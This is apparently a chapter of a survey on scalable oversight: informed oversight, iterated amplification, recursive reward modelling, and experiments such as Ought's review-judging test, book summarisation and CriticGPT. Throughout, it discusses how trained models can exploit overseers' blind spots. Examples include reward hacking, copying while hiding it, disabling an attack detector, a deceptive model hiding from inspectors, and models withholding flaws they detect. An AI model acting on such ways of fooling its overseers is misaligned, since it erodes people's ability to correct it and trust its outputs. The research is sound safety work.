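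The overseer has to find out what knowledge A contains, which is a smaller task than understanding all of A's workings. One reader worried that informed oversight meant reverse-engineering the agent, and that a method so close to programming by hand could never keep up with ordinary machine learning. Christiano gave linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, as a counterexample. Running a regression is far easier than designing the formula by hand, yet the result probably contains no knowledge that the person running it lacks.

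Another approach is to have the agent explain its action. For example, A could produce a picture along with a list of the picture's similarities to pictures from training. The huge set of possible explanations makes training difficult, but a worse problem is that A now has two conflicting goals. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers rewarding the agent with the sum of the overseer's evaluation and a measure of how informative the explanation is. The two goals conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation.

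The copied picture shows how bad the conflict can be. One natural measure of informativeness is how far the explanation moves the overseer's score, multiplied by a weight w. A has three options:

| What A does | Evaluation | Bonus for informing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies and says nothing | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Copies and admits it | 0 | 81w | 81w |
| Draws the plain original, which nobody suspects | 60 | 0 | 60 |

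If w is below 1, A does best by copying and not disclosing it. If w is above 1, A does best by copying and confessing, because it can't get the reward for confessing unless it has copied. No value of w makes the original drawing the best choice. Other measures of informativeness would give different totals, but any such scheme has to stop the agent from hiding bad news without rewarding it for creating some.

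*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes punishing forbidden actions instead. This requires only a method with some nonzero probability of detecting them, and the penalty is inversely proportional to that probability. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued that a punishment should be more severe when it is less certain. If the chance of catching a copy is one in a thousand, a penalty of 100,000 points lowers the expected reward for copying to about −19, which is less than the expected reward for an honest sketch.

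If the detector mistakenly penalizes one original in a thousand because it resembles an existing picture, the expected reward for an original sketch falls to about −40. The agent will also copy about a thousand times, on average, before its first penalty, which will be far larger than any other reward in training. Importance sampling could help with the size of the penalty, but only if the developers can find more cases in which the detector succeeds.

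In a later discussion, Christiano described a way to give the overseer more of what the agent has learned. The planner and its supervisor would see the same data, and the supervisor would be a "head" on the same model, an extra output that uses the same internal processing. People with AI assistance would reward the planner for the consequences they expect from its plans, and the supervisor for the accuracy of its answers. Admitting that a plan has a flaw would then not lower the supervisor's reward, which removes the conflict in the table. People would still have to judge which answers are accurate, including answers about events they can't observe. ARC's camera example isolates this difficulty.

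### Actions the overseer does not understand

Dai proposed a simpler remedy, which is to give an action a low score if the overseer can't follow the reasons for it. The agent would be no better than its overseer for the time being, but later rounds of amplification would produce better overseers.

Christiano replied that some actions work even though it is very hard to find out why, and he suspected that people rely heavily on such regularities. An overseer that rewards only what it understands would not reward these actions. A later overseer might understand them, but perhaps only after the agents had become much more capable and found more sophisticated actions that were just as opaque. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Christiano described an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that people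 cannot follow. They can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up much of what the system could do for them.

Refusing puts a developer at a disadvantage if others don't refuse. A system trained on outcomes gets its reward when the accelerator works, whether or not anyone can follow the physics. An agent with a strict overseer gains nothing from using knowledge the overseer lacks, so it doesn't use that knowledge and falls behind. This would be a much greater handicap than the extra computation Christiano was prepared to accept in ALBA.

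Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action after observing that it had worked. Christiano answered that this brings back the original danger, because the agent may know why the action only appeared to work. Disabling the attack detector, for example, would appear to work because no attacks would be recorded.

Dai suggested that the overseer may be at a disadvantage because the agent has learned from all its training data, while the overseer comes to each decision fresh. Letting the overseer consult the same data might fix that. Christiano agreed that access to the data was a reason to think the problem might be solvable. But training adjusts the agent's parameters over a vast number of examples, and an overseer who read those examples might not notice every pattern the agent had learned. The agent's explanations might not reveal those patterns either. The overseer would also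 need to hear why an action is bad, which suggests having a second system argue against the agent.

It isn't clear what it would mean for an overseer to accept only the actions it understands. Christiano pointed out that every action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't, and that no overseer can rule out the second kind. Dai then suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the idea itself, since people approve of their own plans without foreseeing everything. Christiano answered that people who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually know why it works. The exceptions are lucky guesses and plans found by a very powerful search, and he considered powerful searches dangerous for the same reason.

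Dai made a good point in reply to part of this, which was that people also repeat whatever has worked before. Someone defending a network with an imperfect detector might try different measures until one happened to fool the detector, and then do more of it. Christiano had already accepted that reasoning from past success can bring the risk back, even when the overseer scores an action before seeing its results. He had also accepted that an agent that did without such reasoning would be less competitive. Reinforcement learning may differ mostly in scale, since it can try millions of measures while a person tries a handful.

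The question of how far to trust a record of success came up again in a discussion of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose intuitions ran ahead of his proofs. Suppose a process produces mathematical claims, and every claim anyone has managed to check is true. Its claims may always be true, or only when someone can check them. Both hypotheses predict the same record, so even a thousand successful checks do not change the odds between them. Christiano thought it reasonable to trust the process if the first hypothesis was more probable to begin with. A questioner feared that the odds might be close to even, which would be alarming in a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano asked where that figure came from, and said that being wrong where nobody can check is probably not catastrophic in itself. It becomes catastrophic if the process is telling the truth to win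 trust that it will later exploit, which its output would not reveal.

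## Imitating the overseer or maximising its approval

Training a model on an overseer's scores can reward errors that the overseer doesn't notice, whereas training it to copy the overseer's answers doesn't. But William Saunders (2019) argued in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that, given unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both methods lead to the answer the overseer rates highest. Alignment researchers Wei Dai and Rohin Shah replied that the method he called imitation wasn't imitation.

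### Two ways to update the model

Saunders starts with a model M₁, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, and an overseer M₂, which consists of several copies of M₁ working together. M₂ can rate any candidate answer y by answering the question "How good is answer y?" That rating is s(y), and p(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to y.

What Saunders calls the imitation update searches first and trains afterwards:

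1. Take M₁'s own answer as the best so far.
2. Draw another candidate from the possible answers and have M₂ rate it. If its rating is higher, it becomes the new best.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times.
4. Adjust the model's parameters to make the winning answer more probable.

The other update uses REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. It draws one answer y from the model's own probabilities, then changes the parameters in proportion to

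s(y) × ∇log p(y)

The gradient, written ∇, gives the direction to move the parameters to increase the quantity after it fastest. A step along ∇log p(y) therefore makes the answer y more likely, and the rating s(y) sets the size of the step. The logarithm corrects for how often each answer comes up. Because ∇log p(y) equals ∇p(y)/p(y), an answer with a probability of one in a hundred has its gradient multiplied by a hundred when the model draws it. Over many draws, this multiplication cancels the answer's rarity, and the average step raises the model's expected rating fastest.

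REINFORCE needs only the rating itself, not information about how the rating would change if the answer were slightly different. It can therefore be used when the rating comes from a team's deliberation and there is no formula to differentiate.

A made-up example shows what both updates do when the overseer misjudges an answer. A question has three possible answers. The overseer rates two of them correctly but rates the third as perfect, although it is worthless.

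| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Overseer's score | Average first push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (adequate) | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.0198 |
| B (better) | 0.09 | 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.0160 |
| C (worthless) | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.0038 |

The last column assumes the simplest possible model, which has one adjustable number per answer and uses a standard formula (the softmax) to turn the three numbers into probabilities. The average score at the start is 0.622. On average, REINFORCE changes each answer's number in proportion to p(y) × (s(y) − 0.622), so A's number falls while B's and C's rise. B's number rises about four times as much as C's, because the model draws B nine times as often. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become 89.7%, 9.3% and 1.02%, and the average true value rises very slightly.

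Single steps are much noisier than the average step. If the model draws A, REINFORCE makes A more likely because its rating of 0.6 is positive, even though A is the worst-rated of the three. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average rating of 0.622, from every rating. Drawing A then makes A slightly less likely, and the average step stays the same.

If training continues, B becomes the usual answer and the true value rises close to 0.8. Much later, C replaces B because it has the highest score, and the true value falls to zero. Drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score has the same effect. If the answers are drawn from the starting probabilities, the best-rated of ten has an average true value of about 0.65, up from 0.61 for a single draw. The best-rated of a hundred averages only about 0.29, because there is a 63% chance that C is among them.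 *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* describes the same pattern in real models, where selecting from more candidates with a weak scorer often raised the true accuracy and then lowered it.

Saunders's convergence claim therefore holds in the example, and both updates converge on the worst answer. With limited computation the updates differ, and he expected the search-based one to learn faster when human demonstrations give the model a good start, because it then has less to explore. It might also produce fewer surprises, because it would use only processes that people had demonstrated. REINFORCE could be faster if the starting point is poor or if the model can't reproduce the demonstrations exactly. He thought a practical system would probably combine the two updates.

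### What would count as imitation

Dai couldn't see why a model trained to imitate M₂ should search for the answer M₂ would rate highest. Suppose M₂ considers only a few possibilities when it answers a question, because a longer search seems unsafe. The imitating model should then give the answer that the short search produces, even if M₂ would have rated another answer higher.

Shah agreed that both updates were forms of reinforcement learning. Replacing M₂'s rating with an ordinary reward in the first update would give a reinforcement-learning algorithm that combines random search with gradient steps. To make the model imitate M₂, Shah wrote, developers could ask M₂ many questions, record its answers, and train the model on the pairs, much as in the 2018 experiment. If the team in the example thinks and answers B, the model learns to answer B. C does not affect the training unless someone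 on the team thinks of it.

Saunders replied that he meant a version where the person being imitated may do anything, including starting a search of every possible answer for the one with the highest rating. A faithful imitation of that person would also arrive at C. Developers could tell people to search only a little, but the system might then be much less capable, and someone would have to work out how to limit the search safely.

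Dai and Shah were right that training for approval always searches for high ratings, while training by imitation does so only if the team does. But Saunders identified a weakness in the case for imitation. It is only as safe as the methods the team uses, and the team may be tempted to search when problems are hard. The two kinds of learning are also harder to separate than their names suggest. Christiano said that by imitation learning he often meant inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour and then maximising it, which itself uses reinforcement learning. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* similarly concedes that the case for imitation is less compelling because the line between the two is blurrier than its author used to think.

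Shah also asked why the scheme uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning usually deals with long sequences of actions, where it is hard to work out which action deserves credit for a later reward, but in this scheme the overseer rates each answer immediately.

Christiano answered that a language model still has to produce its answer one word at a time. Shah gave a possible interpretation in which the state is the question plus the words so far, and each action adds one word. Only the action that finishes the answer earns a reward, which is the overseer's rating. The training algorithm can use a prediction of that rating as its baseline. If the predicted rating for an unfinished answer is 0.7 and the finished answer gets 0.9, the words added after that prediction share the credit for the improvement.

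Christiano was happy for people to call this a "contextual bandit" problem, the usual term for making one choice in a given context and getting one reward. Another participant in the discussion suggested that reinforcement learning differs from supervised learning mainly because it has to optimise something it can't differentiate, whether that is the outside world or an overseer's opinion.

### How a reward can improve the overseer

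Saunders had started from a puzzle about Atari games. Suppose an amplified system learns by imitation to judge how good each move is, and a second model learns by reinforcement to choose the moves that the first rates highest. The second model gets better at choosing moves, but it isn't obvious why this would make the first better at judging them. Without that improvement, the method would add little to ordinary reinforcement learning.

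His solution was that judging a move involves subquestions, and that reinforcement learning can improve the answers to those:

- The model learns to answer "What is a good action in this state?" by maximising the answer to "How good is this action?"
- It learns to answer "How good is this action?" by imitating a team that first asks for the most useful information about the action's consequences.
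- It learns to find that information by maximising the answer to "How useful is this information?"

Suppose a move in a maze game looks good because it collects a bonus, but it leads into a dead end. When asked for useful information, an early model might mention the bonus. If the team rates information about traps as more useful, later versions learn to report the dead end. The team then rates the move lower, and the model that chooses moves stops making it. The system could also learn to explain its judgements better in the same way.

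Saunders also suggested treating every question as a request for the answer the overseer would approve of most, and training the system on both the overseer's demonstrations and its ratings. The system could then learn to split problems up better than the people who first showed it how. But after many updates it might behave very differently from those people, and he thought developers might need to limit how far it could move away from them.

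In the maze example, one error could also lead to another. If the team overrates vivid but irrelevant information, the model learns to supply more of it, and the ratings of moves become less accurate. Each new use of reinforcement learning adds another score that must stay reliable when a model is trained to maximise it.

### Flaws that training finds by itself

It seemed to Dai that if M₂ had blind spots of this kind, a long training run would sooner or later sample an answer that exploited one. The update would make that answer more likely, and eventually the model would give it almost every time.

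This can happen without any intent on the model's part. In the three-answer example, the model draws C by chance once in a hundred tries, with no information that C is worthless. Informed oversight might expose a plan to deceive the overseer, but here there is no such plan, because the training process searches for high scores. Saunders accepted the objection and thought it also applied to his imitation update.

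With the KL penalty as a brake, training reaches its optimum when moving a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. The penalised score, s(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p₀(y) is the starting probability, must then be the same for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(s(y)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. For the three answers in the example, this gives:

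| Penalty strength β | A | B | C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 85.2% | 12.7% | 2.1% | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% | 0.96 | 0.13 |

At β = 0.2 the penalty keeps C down to about 6% of answers, but the model is already slightly worse than before training. At β = 0.05, C makes up about 84% of answers. The penalty treats B and C differently only according to how likely each was before training, and at every strength the ratio of C to B grows by a factor of exp(0.2/β). If the overseer gave C its true score of 0, the weak penalty would be a good choice, because the model would answer B about 85% of the time and the average true value would be about 0.77. How strongly the model can safely be trained therefore depends on errors in the score that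 the developers may not know about.

Dai suggested quantilising. The system ranks the answers by score, takes the top fraction q of the starting probability, and draws at random from that part. In the example, the top 10% is all of B and C, so the system gives B nine times in ten and C one time in ten. The average true value is 0.72, higher than with any of the penalties in the table. Quantilising also guarantees that no answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so a flaw that was very rare in the original model stays fairly rare.

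But with q = 1%, the system would select C every time, and a cautious q = 50% would raise the average true value only to about 0.62. A system that can't choose the best plan it finds may also lose out to one that can. Nobody in the discussion knew how to choose a value of q that was both safe and competitive.

Saunders hoped that M₂ could spend more computation on each new candidate as the number of candidates grew. Suppose a check wrongly accepts a bad answer one time in a thousand. After 10,000 bad candidates, the system will have accepted about ten on average. If extra computation instead lowers the error rate for the kth candidate to one in 1,000 × k², the expected number accepted never exceeds 0.0017. This assumes that every misleading answer would fail if the overseer thought about it for long enough. A misleading argument that becomes more persuasive the longer the overseer studies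 it would break the scheme. Saunders also hoped that M₂ could be made safe by rejecting many answers that were probably fine, but he wrote that neither hope had yet been worked out.

Another proposal was to inspect the model during training. In one version, Hubinger has the amplified system check for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the model that supplies the training target changes. The system would use transparency tools, which try to reveal what a network is computing, and would also deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

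A forum discussion added some details. If an attack on the overseer takes at least r training steps to develop, the amplified form of an earlier model could search the next r versions for the last acceptable one, repeatedly halving the range, and restart training there in a way that avoids the problem. If it couldn't tell whether a version was acceptable, it could retrain the model to be more transparent. This assumes that training changes a model gradually and that the overseer can recognise an attack while it is developing. The proposer thought the first assumption was reasonable but called the second a very open question. A sceptic pointed out that a training process with enough computation needn't be sophisticated to find every flaw, and that future training methods might make sudden jumps.

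Christiano suggested keeping the policy close to an attempted imitation, by quantilising or with a KL constraint. His larger concern was that an overseer with exploitable flaws would be dangerous regardless of how the model was trained. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest rating is a good way to solve problems, and he thought a competitive system would have to do it after training as well.

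One reply was that the overseer's own search is probably safer than the search done by training. The overseer knows the particular situation, so it can decide how many candidates to test and avoid generating ones likely to trigger a flaw. Training applies the same precautions everywhere, and its designers have to choose them in advance. This is a good reason to prefer searches that an overseer controls, though the overseer must still know roughly where its own judgement is weak.

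According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), reward hacking has become substantially worse and more sophisticated as developers have scaled up reinforcement learning.

### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

Dai asked why anyone with an amplified overseer would want to take these risks. People usually choose reinforcement learning because they have nobody to demonstrate the task, because rating an attempt takes less effort than demonstrating one, or because they want to surpass the demonstrator. None of these reasons seemed to apply when the overseer could already answer as well as the next model was meant to.

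Christiano's main answer was that he didn't see how developers restricted to imitation could compete with others who used reinforcement learning, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. He said that, depending on how well reinforcement learning worked, giving it up could be a much greater handicap than a tenfold slowdown, which he had earlier thought almost certainly fatal.

He also saw a problem with copying an overseer that is much more capable than the model. Suppose the overseer calculates twenty moves ahead in chess and gives up its queen to start a winning attack. A small model could learn to give up the queen without being able to carry out the attack. It would match many of the overseer's moves and still lose the game. A model trained for the overseer's approval could learn a simpler move that it knows how to follow up. To get the same result by imitation, developers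 would need a measure of the model's closeness to the overseer that reflects which differences matter.

One participant suggested that the overseer could simplify its demonstrations, as a teacher does for a child, raising the difficulty until the model stops learning well and then lowering it. Christiano didn't respond. The suggestion seems reasonable, though an overseer that keeps adjusting its teaching to what the model can learn is itself doing a kind of trial-and-error search.

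There was also a practical reason to use approval at Ought, a non-profit research organisation where Saunders worked on experiments with human participants. He thought approval would be easier to test with people because of the number of steps a task needed and because experts who knew the whole of the material could take part. Ought moved from studying factored cognition, in which people split up the work of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of judging one. Shah explained the change by saying that factored cognition fits training by imitation, while factored evaluation fits training by reward.

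Saunders still thought imitation was more likely to be safe whenever a team could solve a problem in pieces without maximising approval. He wanted to use imitation as much as possible and maximise approval only where necessary. He worried that this might often be necessary, for instance to discover better ways of splitting problems than the ones people already use.

### Ought's test with film reviews

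In January 2020, Ought published a test of whether people who each see only a small part of an argument can together judge the whole. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim using smaller claims, each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each smaller claim.

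The judges never saw the review or the complete argument. Some saw the main claim and the smaller claims, and estimated how likely the main claim was if the smaller ones were true. Others saw one smaller claim with its quotations. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Without any evidence, judges did no better than chance. With the full two-level arguments, the best settings accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. This balance is sensible for an overseer, because rejecting a good answer usually does less harm than rewarding a bad one. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and they were unusually strict. In effect, a step failed if the most sceptical judge gave it less than about a 23% chance of being true.

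Other settings did worse, with overall accuracy between 55% and 67% in three examples. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, even when the claim was false. The results also couldn't show that two levels of argument worked better than one. Ought considered this question among the most interesting to follow up.

To examine the mistakes more closely, Ought used a more ordinary rule, under which 9 false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. In eight of the nine false positives, judges had overlooked missing evidence. One argument claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims mentioned the politics, the ban, and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but none showed that the political message was the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was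 excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert couldn't point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

Short extracts could also mislead. A review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made them seem like high-school students. The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a brief quotation. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations, making individual steps simpler, and using larger arguments, but hadn't yet tested these changes.

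The experiment measured how often judges accept false arguments written by experts, not by a trained model. A policy rewarded for passing the same test could try thousands of arguments and learn which kinds of gap the judges miss. Even the strictest settings let one false claim through, and reinforcement learning would reward the policy for finding more like it.

### Hubinger's comparison

Hubinger compares proposals using four questions. Outer alignment is whether people would want a model that truly pursued the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training would produce such a model. Training competitiveness is how much the system would cost to build, and performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work people want from advanced AI.

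In theory, with unlimited data and a perfect learner, a model trained by imitative amplification would come to match what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), an enormous tree of people who answer questions by asking other people in the tree. Such a tree could still go wrong, but its designers would know what it was made of and could choose the people and their instructions.

With approval-based amplification, the corresponding tree contains trained models between the people. Each model chooses the answer that will get the most approval from the part of the tree that judges it. If models can talk people into approving bad answers, this could happen at every level. Hubinger considered having the judges write their own answers first and then rate how close the model's answer came, which would turn approval back into a form of imitation. He was sceptical, because reading the model's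 answer could still change how the judges thought about the rating.

A critic of this argument pointed out that a tree of people could be perfectly safe if its instructions allowed it to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Calling a tree aligned therefore means little without saying how capable it is, much as Armstrong had said about the agents in ALBA. Hubinger accepted the point and clarified that he thought a tree of carefully instructed people was more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

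Maximising approval trains more efficiently than imitation, since human judgement should give a richer signal than a measure of how closely two answers match. Imitation might still be competitive for work that relies mainly on language and reasoning, but probably not for fine motor control. If some problems need a flash of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce, a perfect imitation of the tree won't solve them either.

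Inner alignment is difficult for both versions. Inspection by an amplified model helps only if the inspector can understand the model it inspects, and that model may become stronger than the system it learned from by finding a more compact way to do the same work. A deceptive model might also be able to hide from a stronger inspector if hiding is easier than detection.

Hubinger favoured working on imitation first and saw ways to combine it with reward later. Developers could train a model to imitate the tree of people as closely as possible, then use that model as the overseer for reinforcement learning. The model trained this way could still exploit its overseer's mistakes, but the overseer would have learned to judge without being rewarded for anyone's approval.

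## People who judge with a model's help: recursive reward modelling and book summaries

Whereas a person scores only the first agent in ALBA, in recursive reward modelling a person judges every agent, with help from earlier agents. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* in November 2018, a month after the first paper on iterated amplification.

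Recursive reward modelling builds on the reward-model method that produced the simulated backflip. Like other forms of training for approval, it assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accepted that this isn't always true. Judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as answering the question, but asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging easier than answering again.

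When judging is also too hard, the scheme goes in steps:

1. People train agent A₁ by ordinary reward modelling on a narrow task that they can judge unaided.
2. A₁ helps a person judge the work of A₂, which is learning a broader task. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements, and A₂ trains against it.
3. A₂ helps a person judge A₃, and so on.

A₁ only has to learn something that makes A₂'s work easier to judge, rather than A₂'s task itself. For example, it could learn to summarise a large amount of data or interpret what goes on inside A₂.

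### Judging a novel

Suppose A₂ is learning to write fantasy novels. Without help, someone would have to read a whole book to give it one score. In Leike and colleagues' example, a helper summarises the plot, checks spelling and grammar, describes how the characters develop, and assesses the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of these jobs, so they can also judge how well the helper does them. To compare two novels, the person might read two plot outlines, two sets of notes on the characters and a few sample pages, then pick the better book, which gives the reward model one comparison.

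The helpers' parts of the evaluation must together cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the plot is original, A₂ loses no reward by copying one, like the agent with the copied picture. Leike and colleagues warned that an agent might push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggested having one agent propose how to split the evaluation and another point out what the split omits.

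They also used an analogy from complexity theory to explain what the helpers add. A person who can check a solution unaided can handle problems of the form "there is an x such that φ(x)", where the agent supplies x and the person checks φ. A helper extends this to

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that some answer x holds up against every objection y. A₂ proposes x, A₁ looks for the most damaging y, and the person only has to check that one objection. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every" to the problems that the person can judge. The analogy assumes that A₁ finds a damaging objection whenever one exists and that the person recognises it, and later experiments tested both assumptions.

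Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next agent, as they can in ALBA. They expected the person to do a smaller share of the work at each step, leaving more of the detail to the helpers.

### Is this iterated amplification?

Christiano thinks recursive reward modelling is a form of iterated amplification, in which the person working with A₁ is the amplified system and reward modelling is the distillation. As he understood it, Leike's team had arrived at the idea mostly independently. He doesn't consider the person essential to amplification.

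The 2018 proposal also calls recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification. But Leike said that while developing recursive reward modelling, the team had understood amplification to mean something quite different, which the paper calls imitating expert reasoning. In the paper's example, an expert works out how many pineapples there are in Denmark by asking for the population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage, then combining the answers. A model learns to reproduce these steps.

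In recursive reward modelling, people judge the agent's results and don't have to demonstrate how to reason. They may also comment on the agent's thinking. Leike and colleagues expected imitation to produce systems that are easier to interpret and trust, but thought it might not be competitive, depending on how good the expert's reasoning is. This trade-off is close to the choice between imitation and approval that Saunders and Christiano discussed a few months later. Imitation and recursive reward modelling both still need someone to divide the problem, either to answer it or to judge the answer.

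### Summarising books that nobody has read

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports the first large test, run by an OpenAI team managed by Christiano and Leike. The team trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Those models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, whereas current models can read a whole novel at once. The experiment remains useful because people set the rewards for every part of the task without reading the whole book.

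A fixed program did the splitting:

1. The program cut the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each, and the model summarised each one in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, leaving about 20 summaries.
3. The program joined up to eight of those at a time, and the model kept summarising until one summary remained. This usually took four layers in all.

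The model also received as many of the earlier summaries from the same layer as would fit, to supply the story so far.

Labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had summarised. In the bottom layer, this was a passage from the book. In the higher layers, it was a set of summaries, which the labellers didn't check against the book. This saved time, because reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarising it took another hour, together over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

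Wu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate summaries written by labellers. Labellers then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and their choices were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Each summary was a separate episode, so the reward for a passage summary didn't depend on how the final summary turned out. Reinforcement learning reduced the variety of the summaries, and at one point the model strongly favoured opening them with someone who "reflects". The team therefore started each new run from the latest imitation-trained model.

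For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries were still much better on average. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation alone at 175 billion parameters, but the improvement was smaller at 6 billion.

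The reinforcement-learning models had also trained on more data, so the team ran a fairer test on passage summaries with the smaller model. Training on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as imitating 10,000 written summaries. Training on 10,000 of each clearly beat imitating 20,000. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect as written summaries. For this task, the results support training on approval over imitation, once imitation has produced a reasonable starting point.

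### How mistakes reached the top

Ratings for whole-book summaries were well below those for any of the separate tasks. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage, and its summary reported a proposal of marriage. A labeller in the next layer would see that summary and not the original passage. Under the project's rules, the labeller would prefer a summary that reported the proposal faithfully, so the reward could favour a summary that misreported the book.

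The model could also leave out important events at any layer. In a mystery, a detail may become important only at the end, long after the model has left it out. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they are the main theme of the book. The model also kept some details without their context. When trained by imitation, it wrote a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that introduced a woman called Laura who had breast cancer, but gave no reason for mentioning her.

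Wu and colleagues considered having labellers judge every summary against the book itself, with the lower-level summaries as an aid. Labellers could then have gone back to the text when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. The team found this approach appealing and thought it might reduce the build-up of errors, but the models could not take in enough text and the labelling would have been harder.

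Training on the higher layers was disappointing too. A model trained on only the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the summary combining them did about as well as one trained on all the layers. The last large model trained on all layers was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected poor tuning and an unsuitable mix of tasks, among other things, and couldn't rule out a bug. They had also found that labellers agreed less often when working from less coherent summaries. This would make the reward noisier in the layers where people depend most on the model's help.

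The book project split the task in a fixed way and didn't train a model to go straight from book to summary, so it left out part of iterated amplification. But it showed that people could usefully reward work on a text they hadn't read.

### Do written critiques help people find flaws?

The lower summaries saved labellers time, but they didn't point out mistakes. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* tested whether a model could help people find them. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write short summaries that answer questions about a text, and to critique such summaries. The model learned both tasks by imitating people, without reinforcement learning.

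Each summary in the main experiment came from the model, from a person doing an honest job, or from the same person deliberately hiding a flaw. Labellers looked for as many flaws as they could, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. For each question, a different labeller handled each of the six resulting conditions. Labellers who were given critiques could adopt one with a single click, edit it, or ignore it.

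Labellers with a model's help found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. Without help, labellers found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they found flaws in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9.

Those figures alone don't show that the help improved the judgements, because labellers might have been accepting bad critiques. The hidden flaws provided a check. The people who had written the misleading summaries knew what was wrong with them and could say whether a labeller had found it:

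| On misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Labellers made more critiques in total, but the proportion that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid critiques also rose, from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, labellers missed the hidden flaw more than half the time, in a task that took about ten minutes at most.

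### Flaws that a model can detect but doesn't report

A helper model may be able to tell that an answer is bad without saying why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by generating two answers and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

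For summaries, the first method picked better answers than the critiques did, even though a person checked the critiques. The gap was about the same for small and large models. The first method also did better on a logic task, but the critiques did better on addition and a reading-comprehension test, so the gap seems to depend on the task.

Part of the explanation may be harmless. For example, the model might recognise the writing style of a labeller who often makes mistakes, which would help it estimate quality without identifying any particular flaw. But the result also fits the worry behind informed oversight. If the policy and the helper are the same model, a flaw that the model detects but doesn't report can keep earning reward, because people can act only on the flaws they hear about.

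### CriticGPT and its false alarms

Two years later, OpenAI trained critics by reinforcement learning and tested them on computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) called the resulting model, from the GPT-4 family, CriticGPT.

Training a critic by reward needs someone to judge the critiques, which is hard if nobody knows what is wrong with the code. The team dealt with this by planting mistakes:

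1. A contractor added a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written and described it as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing where the bug was.
4. A reward model learned from these rankings, and CriticGPT trained against it.

The planted bug provided some ground truth. When the team trained critics only on unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and the resulting critics were much worse.

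CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the contractors who reviewed the same code. Those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

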